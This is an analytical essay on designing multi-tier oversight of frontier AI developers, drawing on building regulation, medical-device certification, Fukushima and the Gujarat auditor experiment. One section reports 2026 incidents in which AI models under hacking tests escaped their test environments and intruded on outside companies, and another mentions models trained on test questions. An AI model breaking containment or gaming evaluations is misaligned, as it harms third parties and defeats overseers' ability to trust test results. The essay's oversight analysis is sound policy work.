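Three years after it took over, the regulator still takes far longer than the law allows. The times for external repairs include a few very old cases. Those submitted in 2026 are moving faster, but they still take 22 to 26 weeks, around three times the limit.

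The high approval rates leave out applications that the regulator returned as incomplete or that applicants withdrew. Between April and June 2026, the regulator approved about 77% of the applications it decided in these three categories, but only about 40% of all those it closed. The early figure that Apps reports was 31% on that broader measure. Applications have probably improved, but by less than the high approval rates suggest.

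An office with a large backlog can work much faster and still not catch up. Over those 12 weeks, the regulator received 705 applications of all kinds and closed 729, or about 59 in and 61 out each week. At the end of June it had 1,505 in progress. To decide cases in 12 weeks on average, with 59 arriving each week, it could have only about 700 in progress. Reducing the backlog to that level by two cases a week would take nearly eight years.

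The backlog grew instead. The government had announced a levy on new housing from 1 October, and property developers hurried to apply before then. Monthly submissions of affected projects rose from 17 in July to 64 in September, then fell to six in October. By 5 October the regulator had 1,706 live applications, according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026). AI developers might cause a similar rush if several prepared new models for release just before a stricter testing rule took effect.

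Small jobs take up much of the queue. Internal refurbishment made up 952 of the 1,505 cases in June, and the Lords committee had already asked the government to exempt less safety-critical work from review or give it a simpler process. An AI law could cause the same problem if it required a full review of every minor model update.

Nobody yet knows whether the faster approvals were reviewed as carefully as the slower ones. No new building that passed gateway 2 has reached its final assessment at gateway 3, where inspectors would find anything the design review missed. Until some do, a rising approval rate could mean better designs, less scrutiny, or both.

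The workload has also affected the regulator's other main job, overseeing the local authorities and private companies that still check most buildings in England. The Building Control Independent Panel heard that decisions on high-rises were putting this oversight under increasing pressure, and suggested that the government consider a separate national body for those decisions. ARI's regulator would also have two jobs, examining developers and inspecting the IVOs. Developers would complain if their examinations fell behind, but few people would notice late inspections of IVOs.

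### A shortage of private checkers

Private checkers can fall behind too. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which replaced older rules after a scandal over defective breast implants, requires notified bodies to examine most devices above the lowest risk class. When it took effect in May 2021, notified bodies had to qualify again under stricter criteria, and manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already on the market. Most of the old certificates were due to expire by May 2024.

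By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to figures the European Commission gave when it proposed extending the deadlines in January 2023. Fewer than 40 notified bodies had qualified, and adding more was slow because national and EU assessors had to examine each candidate first. Hospitals risked losing devices they had used safely for years because no notified body was free to examine them.

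In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, for manufacturers that met certain conditions. This delayed the stricter rules to give the notified bodies more time, whereas the wait for England's regulator held up the buildings themselves. The FRONTIER Act allows for the same problem by delaying the start for IVOs.

Improving the private checkers partly caused the shortage, because stricter criteria excluded some firms and gave the rest more work on each device. A legislature that wants competent, independent AI verifiers should expect few at first. Paying more probably won't solve this, since new specialists need time to train and new firms to qualify.

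### Volume or competence?

ARI says the limit on government examinations will probably be "one of volume, not competence". It thinks officials can keep deep expertise but may not be able to continuously examine every developer in every risk area, especially as the number of developers grows.

England's experience supports part of this claim. The Building Safety Regulator could recognize a dangerous design, but for a long time it could not review enough designs. Its output rose when it hired people and changed its procedures. However, its officials told the Lords that only 600 inspectors in the whole system were qualified to work on high-rises. The Building Control Independent Panel estimates that building control as a whole is short about 2,000 inspectors, and it expects another 1,500 to retire by 2035. Local authorities also lose newly trained inspectors to private firms that pay more. When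 competent inspectors are that scarce, too few reviews get done because too few people are qualified to do them, and contracting out the work mostly changes who employs those people.

AI evaluation may be more flexible. Researchers can move into it from neighboring fields, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible. Software could compare every model's test date with its access log in minutes, so one examiner could cover far more models. Interviewing staff and deciding whether a crashed test counts as a test would be much harder to automate.

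The jobs that ARI reserves for officials, such as judging frameworks and inspecting the IVOs, need the most experienced people. Private verifiers would therefore mainly take over the government work that is easiest to staff.

An experiment in India also raises doubt about how much additional inspections achieve. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator to raise the number of inspections at randomly chosen industrial plants to the prescribed minimum. These plants were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator did not find more of the extreme polluters, which emitted at least five times the legal limit, or impose more of the costly penalties. Compliance rose only slightly, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

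The regulator had already been sending inspectors to the plants it suspected most, and it reserved heavy penalties for the worst of them. The extra visits therefore went mostly to plants that were unlikely to face heavy penalties. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections of plants the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

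Frontier AI has a handful of developers, not thousands of factories, so a regulator could visit all of them. It would still have to choose which models and promises to check. Doubling the number of examinations might achieve little if the new ones covered public chatbots that many people had already tested, while the company's researchers were using an untested model internally. An examiner needs to know how the developer works to find that model, and the company needs to expect a real penalty if the examiner finds it.

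## How errors pass from one tier to the next

A regulator that oversees private verifiers saves time by reviewing only some of their files. It might review the files in which a verifier reports a violation, to check that the accusation is fair, or the files the verifier has cleared, to look for violations it missed. These two policies lead to very different errors, even with equally competent staff.

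### The same checks, connected differently

Suppose developers have made 1,000 promises and broken 100 of them. A checker examines all 1,000, misses 20% of the violations and wrongly reports 5% of the 900 kept promises as broken. It therefore misses 20 violations and falsely accuses developers 45 times.

Adding a second checker with the same error rates, and letting either one object, reduces missed violations but increases false alarms. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, both miss a violation in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of violations, and at least one raises a false alarm in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of clean cases.

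Suppose instead that the upper checker sees only the files that the lower one has flagged, and a violation counts only if both find it. Together they catch 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of violations and miss 36%. The false alarm rate falls to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

The table compares these arrangements with one in which two checkers examine every file and a third decides whenever they disagree.

| Arrangement | Violations missed, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 clean cases | Examinations needed |
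|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20 | 45 | 1,000 |
| Two checkers, either can object | 4 | 88 | 1,875 |
| Two checkers, the upper must confirm | 36 | 2 | 1,125 |
| Two checkers and a tie-breaker | 10 | 7 | about 2,120 |

A regulator that reviews only the verifier's accusations makes the system miss nearly twice as many violations as the verifier would have missed alone, because the regulator can reject a finding but never add one. A busy agency could easily fall into this arrangement without choosing it. Reviewing accusations takes only 125 extra examinations, and an official with too much to read will open the reports that describe a problem before the 875 that don't. The official might therefore never open the IVO's clean report on the skipped biological test.

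The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the general problem in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which considers organizations whose members sometimes accept bad projects or reject good ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both the lower and upper levels approve it, while in a polyarchy either can approve it alone. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but it also rejects more good ones.

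Applying this to AI developers requires deciding what counts as the project. If the project is the release of a model, each checker in a hierarchy can stop it, so few violations escape. If it is an accusation against a developer, both checkers must agree, so many violations escape. Which error will be more common therefore depends on whether the regulator opens the verifier's clean reports or only its accusations, and this can't be read from an organization chart that places the regulator above the verifier.

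*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the model to groups that vote and also accounts for the hours people spend on evaluation. The tie-breaker in the table is a simple committee of this kind. It makes fewer errors of both types than one checker but takes a little more than twice the work.

Whether extra false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much harm they do and how often developers break their promises. Replacing one checker with two that can each object catches 16 more violations and causes 43 more false alarms. Ignoring the extra work, the change is worthwhile if a missed violation does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. If developers had broken only 10 of the 1,000 promises, the change would catch between one and two more violations and cause 47 more false alarms, so a missed violation would have to do about 29 times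 as much harm as a false alarm to justify it.

A developer falsely accused of skipping the biological test might spend an afternoon showing an official the access log. Missing a real violation could easily be more than 29 times as bad. The two harms are much closer if a false alarm takes a model off the market for 45 days. A law could therefore let either tier start an inquiry but require confirmation before anyone stops a model, much as the FRONTIER Act does for emergencies.

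The reasoning behind the 4% figure also underlies an old defense of overlapping government agencies. Administrative reformers usually regarded duplication as waste, but in 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that it could be a form of protection, as it is in an aircraft with backups for its vital systems. Michael Ting restates Landau's argument in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (2002), writing that redundancy insures the government against random failures in any single agency. If failures are random, and a mistake by one checker makes a mistake by another no more likely, this insurance looks cheap. Each additional checker costs about as much as the last and cuts the share of violations that everyone misses by four-fifths, from 20% with one checker to 4% with two, 0.8% with three and 0.16% with four.

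### When everyone misses the same violation

Common-cause failures break that assumption, and reliability engineers allow for them with a simple approximation. Let *m* be the share of violations that each checker misses, and let *b* be the fraction of those misses that come from a cause the checkers share. Then

share that both miss = *bm* + ((1 − *b*)*m*)²

The first term is the rate of misses from the shared cause, which makes both checkers miss the same violation. The second is the rate at which their remaining misses coincide by chance. If each checker misses 20% of violations and half of those misses have a shared cause, the pair misses 0.10 + 0.10² = 11%, almost three times the 4% that independent checkers would miss.

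| Misses that have a shared cause | Two checkers both miss | Three checkers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 11% | 10.1% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

When half of the misses have a shared cause, adding a third checker lowers the combined miss rate by less than one percentage point. Adding more checkers cannot bring it below *bm*, the rate of misses with a shared cause, which is 10% in this example. Giving the two existing checkers more varied evidence, so that only a quarter of their misses have a shared cause, lowers the combined rate by almost four points.

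Checkers can miss the same violations even if they share no supplier, method or employee, because some violations are harder to find than others. Suppose 80 of the 100 violations are careless, and each checker misses 5% of them. The developer has hidden the other 20, and each checker misses 80% of those. One checker still misses 20 violations, four careless and 16 hidden. Two checkers working separately would miss about 13, nearly all of them hidden.

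A second tier of review helps catch hidden violations mostly when it examines different evidence from the first. If the developer has altered the test summary, having a second reviewer read it is almost useless, however independent that reviewer is. Comparing the summary with the access log might expose the change, and so might interviewing the engineer who set up the model. Two teams from one agency that use different records could therefore catch more violations than two separate organizations that use the same ones.

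Common causes are also one of three reasons the political scientist Scott Sagan gives for doubting that more guards make nuclear plants safer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts testifying to Congress urged American nuclear facilities to add guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that this could backfire. For instance, each new guard might secretly be working with the attackers, and one traitor who knows the defenses could defeat all of them. Sagan's other two reasons concern how people behave when they know someone else is also on guard.

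### When each checker relies on the other

The calculations so far assume that a checker works just as hard when there is another tier. Suppose instead that each checker relies on the other, takes less care and misses 45% of violations. If their mistakes are still independent, the pair misses 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, which is no better than one careful checker. If half of the misses have a shared cause, the pair misses about 28%, which is worse than one careful checker.

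Errors can pass from one tier to the next even when every checker is honest. Suppose one file in ten contains a violation, and a careful check costs $60,000 more than a quick one. A careful check misses 20% of violations and a quick one misses 45%. If nobody finds a violation, each checker responsible loses $3 million in business. For a checker working alone, a careful check prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.25 × $3 million, or $75,000 a file, so it is worth the extra $60,000.

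A careful colleague would have caught four out of five of those violations anyway, so the benefit of checking carefully falls to $15,000. Each checker now has a reason to do the quick check. If both do, the benefit of returning to careful work is about $34,000, which is still too little to justify it. The pair therefore performs only as well as one careful checker, although the developer pays for two.

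Under a different rule, each checker would lose the $3 million whenever it missed a violation, even if the other checker found it. Care would again be worth $75,000 to each. This works only if both checkers record their findings before seeing each other's, and someone compares the two.

Sagan calls this loss of effort social shirking, and his example is more pessimistic. He assumes that a lone guard would stop an attack 75% of the time and that each extra guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. A force of six would then be useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on the form of this assumption. If each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the force's effectiveness never falls to zero. The table compares Sagan's assumption with two of Bunn's alternatives,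 assuming that the force succeeds if at least one guard does.

| Guards | Sagan: each loses 15 points per extra guard | Bunn: each loses 15% of current value | Bunn: each loses 5% of current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard helps under every assumption. Bunn thinks Sagan's version is the least plausible, because many facilities use large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't believe that six guards are useless. He also notes that there are no public data on how strong the effect is.

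Extra guards may make each other braver. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight. Similarly, a small verifier might be more willing to accuse a powerful developer if it knew that a regulator would read the same logs. But Bunn also reports evidence that the rush to add guards after 2001 led some plants to overwork their staff, shorten training and check recruits less thoroughly. If a new law created a sudden demand for AI auditors, auditing firms might do the same.

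Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. A research team might start using an untested model sooner if it trusted two outside bodies to catch any serious mistake. If a second tier cut the miss rate from 20% to 11% but developers broke 200 promises instead of 100, undetected violations would rise from 20 to 22.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three hypotheses by simulating the addition of guards to a generic security system, and the results supported two of them. A simulation can show that a system could backfire under certain assumptions, but it cannot measure how much real auditors would reduce their effort. For guards, Bunn suggests studying this with data from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already have to undergo. A regulator of AI auditors could plant the same violation in practice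 files for two groups of auditors, tell only one group that another tier would review its work, and compare how often each group found the violation.

Whether a second agency helps also depends on what the agencies want. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) presents a game-theoretic model in which a politician chooses how many agencies to assign to a task, and the agencies have their own preferences and choose how hard to work. In the model, extra agencies can help a politician whose goals differ from theirs. They help less if even one agency roughly shares the politician's goals, because the agencies may leave the work to each other and achieve less together than one would alone.

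In Ting's model, a legislature has reason to add a tier when it suspects capture, but reason to be cautious about adding one when it already has a committed regulator. Redundancy may also be unnecessary in the model if the politician can take the task away from an agency. The credible threat of losing its license might therefore keep an IVO as careful as adding a second IVO would, provided somebody notices when the first one fails.

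### Japan's double check

Japan had a second tier of review for nuclear safety, and three inquiries and many scholars have examined why it did not prevent the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's nuclear power plants. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission was a second tier above NISA, and the prime minister appointed its members with parliament's approval. The Commission reviewed NISA's safety examinations, a procedure known as the double check, and was supposed to find any dangers NISA had overlooked. It could also make recommendations in the prime minister's name.

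In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of them melted down. NAIIC (2012), the report of an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament, found that the plant's owner, TEPCO, had passed up many chances to take precautions and that the regulators, NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, had gone along with it. TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cause a total loss of power. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this but gave it no specific instructions. The government's own inquiry also concluded that TEPCO and NISA had prepared inadequately for tsunamis and severe accidents.

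The rules on power failures show why a second review made so little difference. The Nuclear Safety Commission wrote the guidelines that reviewers used to judge a plant's design, and those guidelines exempted plants from having to withstand a long blackout. According to NAIIC, the Commission told plant operators that they need not consider such a blackout, then asked the operators themselves to write the justification. A NISA examiner and a Commission reviewer who followed the guidelines would both have approved a plant that could not survive a long loss of power, so the fraction *b* was close to 1 for this danger.

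Both tiers could therefore check compliance correctly and still leave the plant in danger, because the mistake was in the guidelines. Only an adequacy check by someone who doubted the guidelines would have exposed the mistake. A verifier and a regulator would fail in the same way if both checked only the timing of the forty microbiology questions.

The tiers also shared an incentive to go easy on the industry. NISA's parent ministry wanted nuclear power to grow, and the Commission's last chairman acknowledged receiving 4 million yen from a reactor manufacturer, though he said it had not influenced his decisions. It is harder to tell whether NISA's staff took less care because they expected the Commission to check their work. The shared guidelines and the deference to the industry could explain the failure even if no one shirked.

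In September 2012 Japan abolished both bodies and gave their work to a single new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, under the Ministry of the Environment. Supporters of a single regulator can fairly cite Japan as a country that tried two tiers and gave one up. But the reform also separated the regulator from the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and Japan tightened its safety standards at about the same time. If the new system is safer, nobody can say how much of the improvement comes from having one tier.

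The accident is also an imperfect test of the double check, because the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi received their original permits before either body existed. The two tiers could have caught the problem only in later reviews. The case is strong evidence against adding a reviewer that uses the lower tier's guidelines and has the same reasons to be lenient, but it is much weaker evidence about a second tier with its own standards and evidence.

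### Shared suppliers in AI testing

AI developers have already had a common-cause failure in testing their models' hacking skills. Several developers use the same startup, Irregular, to run these tests. In 2026, Meta and Google each reported that a model had intruded on outside companies during tests with Irregular, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported similar cases.

The models were supposed to be working in a closed simulation, but the test environment was connected to the internet. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google's incidents happened in May. Irregular told the developers in late July, and the public learned of the four companies' cases in separate announcements over seven weeks. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) treats the cases as a problem of managing suppliers rather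 than a sign of what models can do, because they involved one badly configured test environment.

If the four developers had used separate test environments, each with a 10% chance of this mistake, the chance of all four making it would have been one in 10,000. With one shared environment, it would have been one in ten. Readers could easily have taken the later announcements as independent confirmation of a trend, though Irregular has said all four were part of the same issue.

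In May and June, at least three groups might have noticed the intrusions: Irregular, the developers and the companies whose systems the models had entered. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing its own tests, and told Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July. According to Anthropic, the two organizations it reached had not detected anything. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI of a case involving OpenAI's models. One customer's careful review seems to have come shortly before the others heard about their cases, which is an argument for having several parties examine the same supplier, each with its own access to the records.

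Government evaluators make mistakes too. At about the same time, the UK AI Security Institute had a separate problem when some models it had deliberately given internet access for a test acted outside the permitted area. OpenAI (2026) says the test began on 25 July, and that the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute's setup differed from Irregular's, its tests went wrong for a different reason, and its own monitoring caught the problem within days. This is some evidence that a developer tested by both would be safer than one tested twice by either, although two evaluators are too few to prove it.

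These were failures to contain a model, and none of the developers has suggested that Irregular overlooked a violation. But a shared supplier could also cause violations to be overlooked. If a contractor's scoring software marked dangerous answers as harmless, every developer that used it would get a falsely reassuring result, and so would an IVO or a regulator that hired the same contractor to confirm it. Internet access can also distort a test, because a model meant to solve a problem alone might find help online.

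Sharing a supplier also has advantages. When Irregular learned of the flaw, it could warn several developers at once and change the environment for all of them. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tested and did not plan to restore access without a new way of containing the models. If five smaller contractors had done the work, each might have made a different mistake and had to discover it separately.

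But customers and regulators can learn from a supplier's experience only if the supplier shares it. In The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, a company spokesperson declined to say whether the same flaw had affected other clients. Irregular later published findings from its internal investigation, but The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* says they still omitted the total number of incidents. Without that number, a regulator cannot tell how many developers' test results depend on the faulty environment. A law could require contractors to report such errors directly to the regulator, instead of leaving competing companies to decide what to pass on.

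Two checkers may use the same contractor without knowing it if their contracts are confidential. The subcontractors that Brundage and colleagues recommend would widen an auditor's expertise, but very few firms may be able to test for biological or hacking risks. Suppose three firms can, with 60%, 20% and 20% of the market. If a verifier and a regulator choose independently and in proportion to those shares, the chance of both picking the same firm is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 44%.

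A shared set of test questions raises a similar problem. If every developer's model answers the same questions, a regulator can compare the results and see whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. But a gap in the questions then affects every result. A developer might also train its model, deliberately or by accident, on material that contains the questions. The score would then be misleading, and a second tier that repeated the test would get the same score.

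Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only validating those the company selected, and to have protection against gaming. As a compromise, all tiers could share a set of questions for comparison while each keeps some others private. For the biological test, a regulator might repeat a tenth of the developer's questions to check the reported score, then spend the rest of its time on new ones.

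Automated checking may create another common cause of error. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for example, that AI could summarize material too sensitive for auditors to see directly. If a verifier and a regulator both used the same model to read a developer's logs, they might both overlook the same entry. If the developer had made that model, they would also be relying on the company they were supposed to check. The regulator could use a different model and have a person read a random sample of the original log entries that neither model had flagged.

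## Who checks the checkers: selection, payment and back-checks

A verifier may miss a violation by honest mistake, or it may see the violation and leave it out of the report because it wants the developer's business again next year. If nobody examines the verifier's work, it faces no penalty for the omission.

### How a checker comes to side with the checked

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studies an organization with three levels. A principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. In his main example, a worker makes pieces that may be faulty. The supervisor tests a sample and reports how many are bad, while the principal sees only that the pieces have arrived.

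If the principal can see every payment among the three, the principal can easily solve the problem by paying the supervisor a fixed salary, which gives the supervisor no reason to lie, and paying the worker less when the supervisor reports more faults. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, the worker can offer a share of the money gained from a favorable report. In Tirole's example, the supervisor then becomes useless, and the principal would do better not to hire one.

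The same reasoning applies if the public is the principal, an IVO is the supervisor and a developer is the agent. Tirole expects that the secret reward usually isn't cash. A developer can instead renew the IVO's contract, buy other services from it or offer its staff jobs. Tirole cites studies of two French state organizations in which foremen mostly sided with the employees they supervised.

Long relationships make such exchanges easier to sustain, because each side can return a favor later. Tirole thinks this helps explain why organizations hire outside consultants and why governments keep independent, mobile corps of civil servants. Bank-style supervision runs this risk because officials learn about a developer by staying close to it. Rotating the officials, as Wills and ARI both suggest, makes them more independent but loses some of that knowledge. The theory also applies when the supervisor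 is a public body. One of Tirole's examples has voters at the top, a government in the middle and a regulated company at the bottom.

As *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (1999) explains, Tirole showed in later work that a supervisor who might collude can still be worth employing if the supervisor's evidence is "hard" and secret payments are costly to arrange. The supervisor can hide hard evidence, though others can verify it. An access log with reliable dates is hard evidence, but an opinion that a safety framework is good enough is much softer. An official would therefore have little evidence to prove that a verifier had skewed that opinion.

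A verifier can be corrupt without writing anything false. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a supervisor who misreports what it found from one who accepts a reward to stop looking. An IVO that accepted such a reward might read the developer's summary of the biological test, never open the log, and truthfully report that it had found no violation. To expose this, a regulator would have to examine how the IVO did its work, as well as whether its conclusions were right.

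Heavier fines on developers can make collusion with verifiers worse. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who use auditors' reports to control a manager who knows more than they do. Raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe the manager will offer the auditor. A developer facing a $10 million fine would pay up to $10 million for a verifier's silence, and one facing a $245 million fine would pay far more. Auditors are useful in the model only if the manager has a lot to lose, so the model doesn't favor low penalties in general. But it suggests that a legislature should raise the penalties for verifiers when it raises those for developers.

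Kofman and Lawarree also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but assumed to be honest. A verifier that a developer selects and pays is a separate organization, but its incentives are closer to those of the internal auditors in the model.

### Whether the chain has to be endless

If a verifier needs checking, whoever checks it may need checking too. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, took up this problem in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He contrasts the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought guards untrustworthy, with a character in Plato's *Republic* who finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If every guard needs another, enforcement looks impossible, because the supply of guards is finite.

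Hurwicz gives several ways to end the chain:

- Some rules enforce themselves physically, like the spikes at a parking lot exit that slash the tires of anyone who leaves the wrong way. Software that locks an untested model works the same way.
- Some people enforce rules because they believe in them. Hurwicz calls them intervenors and says that well-functioning societies try to pick their judges and rulers from among them.
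- Voters can remove officials who tolerate corrupt subordinates, and those subordinates in turn guard the voters.
- Guards can watch each other in a circle, so that the first guard watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third.
- Ambition can do the work of honesty. In one agency, staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials ran a sting operation that advanced their own careers.

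The last two ideas could help with AI verifiers. Practice files with planted violations would work as stings, and a regulator could reward a verifier for exposing a rival's bad work. A circle is riskier, because three firms that inspect each other can agree to be lenient. Voters are a weak guard because, although they can punish a regulator after a disaster, they won't know that an IVO has been reading summaries instead of logs unless someone publishes the fact.

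Juvenal asked who will guard the guards. Hurwicz's answer is that the chain of checkers can be short if the person at the end of it gains from honest enforcement. In a layered design, the regulator therefore needs a reason to find its verifiers' faults. An agency that has just licensed five IVOs may be reluctant to announce that two of them are inadequate.

### How many audits to re-examine

A back-check works as a deterrent only if the verifier expects to lose more from leniency than it gains. Let *p* be the chance that someone re-examines a given audit, *d* the chance that the re-examination finds the fault, *L* the auditor's loss if it does, and *G* the auditor's gain from leniency. Honesty pays when

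*p* × *d* × *L* > *G*

Suppose a developer's goodwill is worth $2 million to its verifier, a back-check finds a hidden fault 80% of the time, and the verifier would lose $20 million in fines and future business if caught. Then *p*, the share of audits the regulator redoes, must be at least 2 / (0.8 × 20) = 12.5%, or one in eight. If the verifier would lose less, the regulator has to redo more audits.

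| Auditor's loss if a back-check finds the fault | Smallest share of audits to re-examine |
|---|---|
| $40 million | 6.25% |
| $20 million | 12.5% |
| $10 million | 25% |
| $5 million | 50% |
| $2.5 million | 100% |
| $1 million | No share is enough |

Immunity from lawsuits, like that in the FRONTIER Act, moves an IVO down this table, as does a rule that lets a disgraced firm register again under a new name. If a regulator can revoke an IVO's license but would never dare to because that IVO has most of the market, the IVO is effectively in the bottom row.

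The gain from leniency can also be much larger than $2 million. If a verifier stands to lose $20 million and each re-examination has an 80% chance of detecting leniency, even re-examining every audit deters bribes only up to $16 million. The loss also has to grow with the offense. A verifier that is lenient toward ten clients, at $2 million each, gains $20 million. If the most it can lose is one license worth $20 million, no rate of back-checks will make honesty more profitable, though early discovery would limit the gains.

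The formula assumes that verifiers decide by weighing what they stand to gain or lose, but many auditors don't. Some would never hide a violation, and others would hide one without admitting it to themselves. The formula also treats every file alike, but a verifier that can guess which files the regulator will open can be honest in those and lenient in the rest. The regulator therefore has to choose at least some files at random and without warning.

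The evidence must also still exist when the back-check takes place. If a developer deletes its access logs after six months, *d* falls sharply for any audit older than that. California's requirement to keep audit documents for ten years helps, but an official who is never sent the reports must first find out that the files exist.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire outside environmental auditors since 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on this system with the state's pollution regulator, alongside their test of additional inspections, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

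On paper, the system already had strong safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone examined the auditors' work. Plants in the ordinary system paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around $800. For $480, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

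The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the 20% figure but not which readings the colleges would check.
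- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings.

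| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the colleges put in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement wasn't due to the new system attracting more honest firms. Nor was it simply because the higher fee left firms better off, since these firms had the extra money whichever system they were working under.

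About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at plants in the new system than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the decline was in water pollution. The effect on air pollution was small and statistically insignificant, and so was the rise in the share of readings within the legal limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the average difference, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

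The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, which makes sense because their owners had the most to fear from an accurate audit. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off over 70% of the time when its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

#### What the experiment cannot separate

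Random assignment, central payment at a higher fee, and back-checks began at the same time, so the Gujarat experiment can't show how much each contributed or whether a common fund for fees would work alone. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. An auditor that was paid more but not back-checked could take the money without doing better audits, and one that was back-checked but still chosen by its clients would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

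The bonus is a partial exception because it came a year later. Reported pollution had been falling in the new system, then rose abruptly when the bonus began, but did not jump similarly at the other plants. This suggests that paying for accuracy had a separate effect. But every auditor in the new system got the bonus at the same time, so the evidence is weaker than a random comparison, and something else that changed only for those plants that year could explain the rise. Tentative evidence also supports back-checks, since audit firms at plants under the old system reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-measured one of their clients.

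Another study that Duflo and colleagues cite supports the idea that pay and checking work together. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, but only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. The deterrence condition predicts this, because a better-paid official has more to lose, but that loss deters only if there is some chance of being caught. Gujarat's old threat to strike off dishonest auditors was weak for the same reason.

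The new system cost about $1,300 per plant and, on a very tentative estimate, brought benefits of $7,300. It lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The regulator still adopted part of the system. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academics in 2012, and began to implement the changes in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment.

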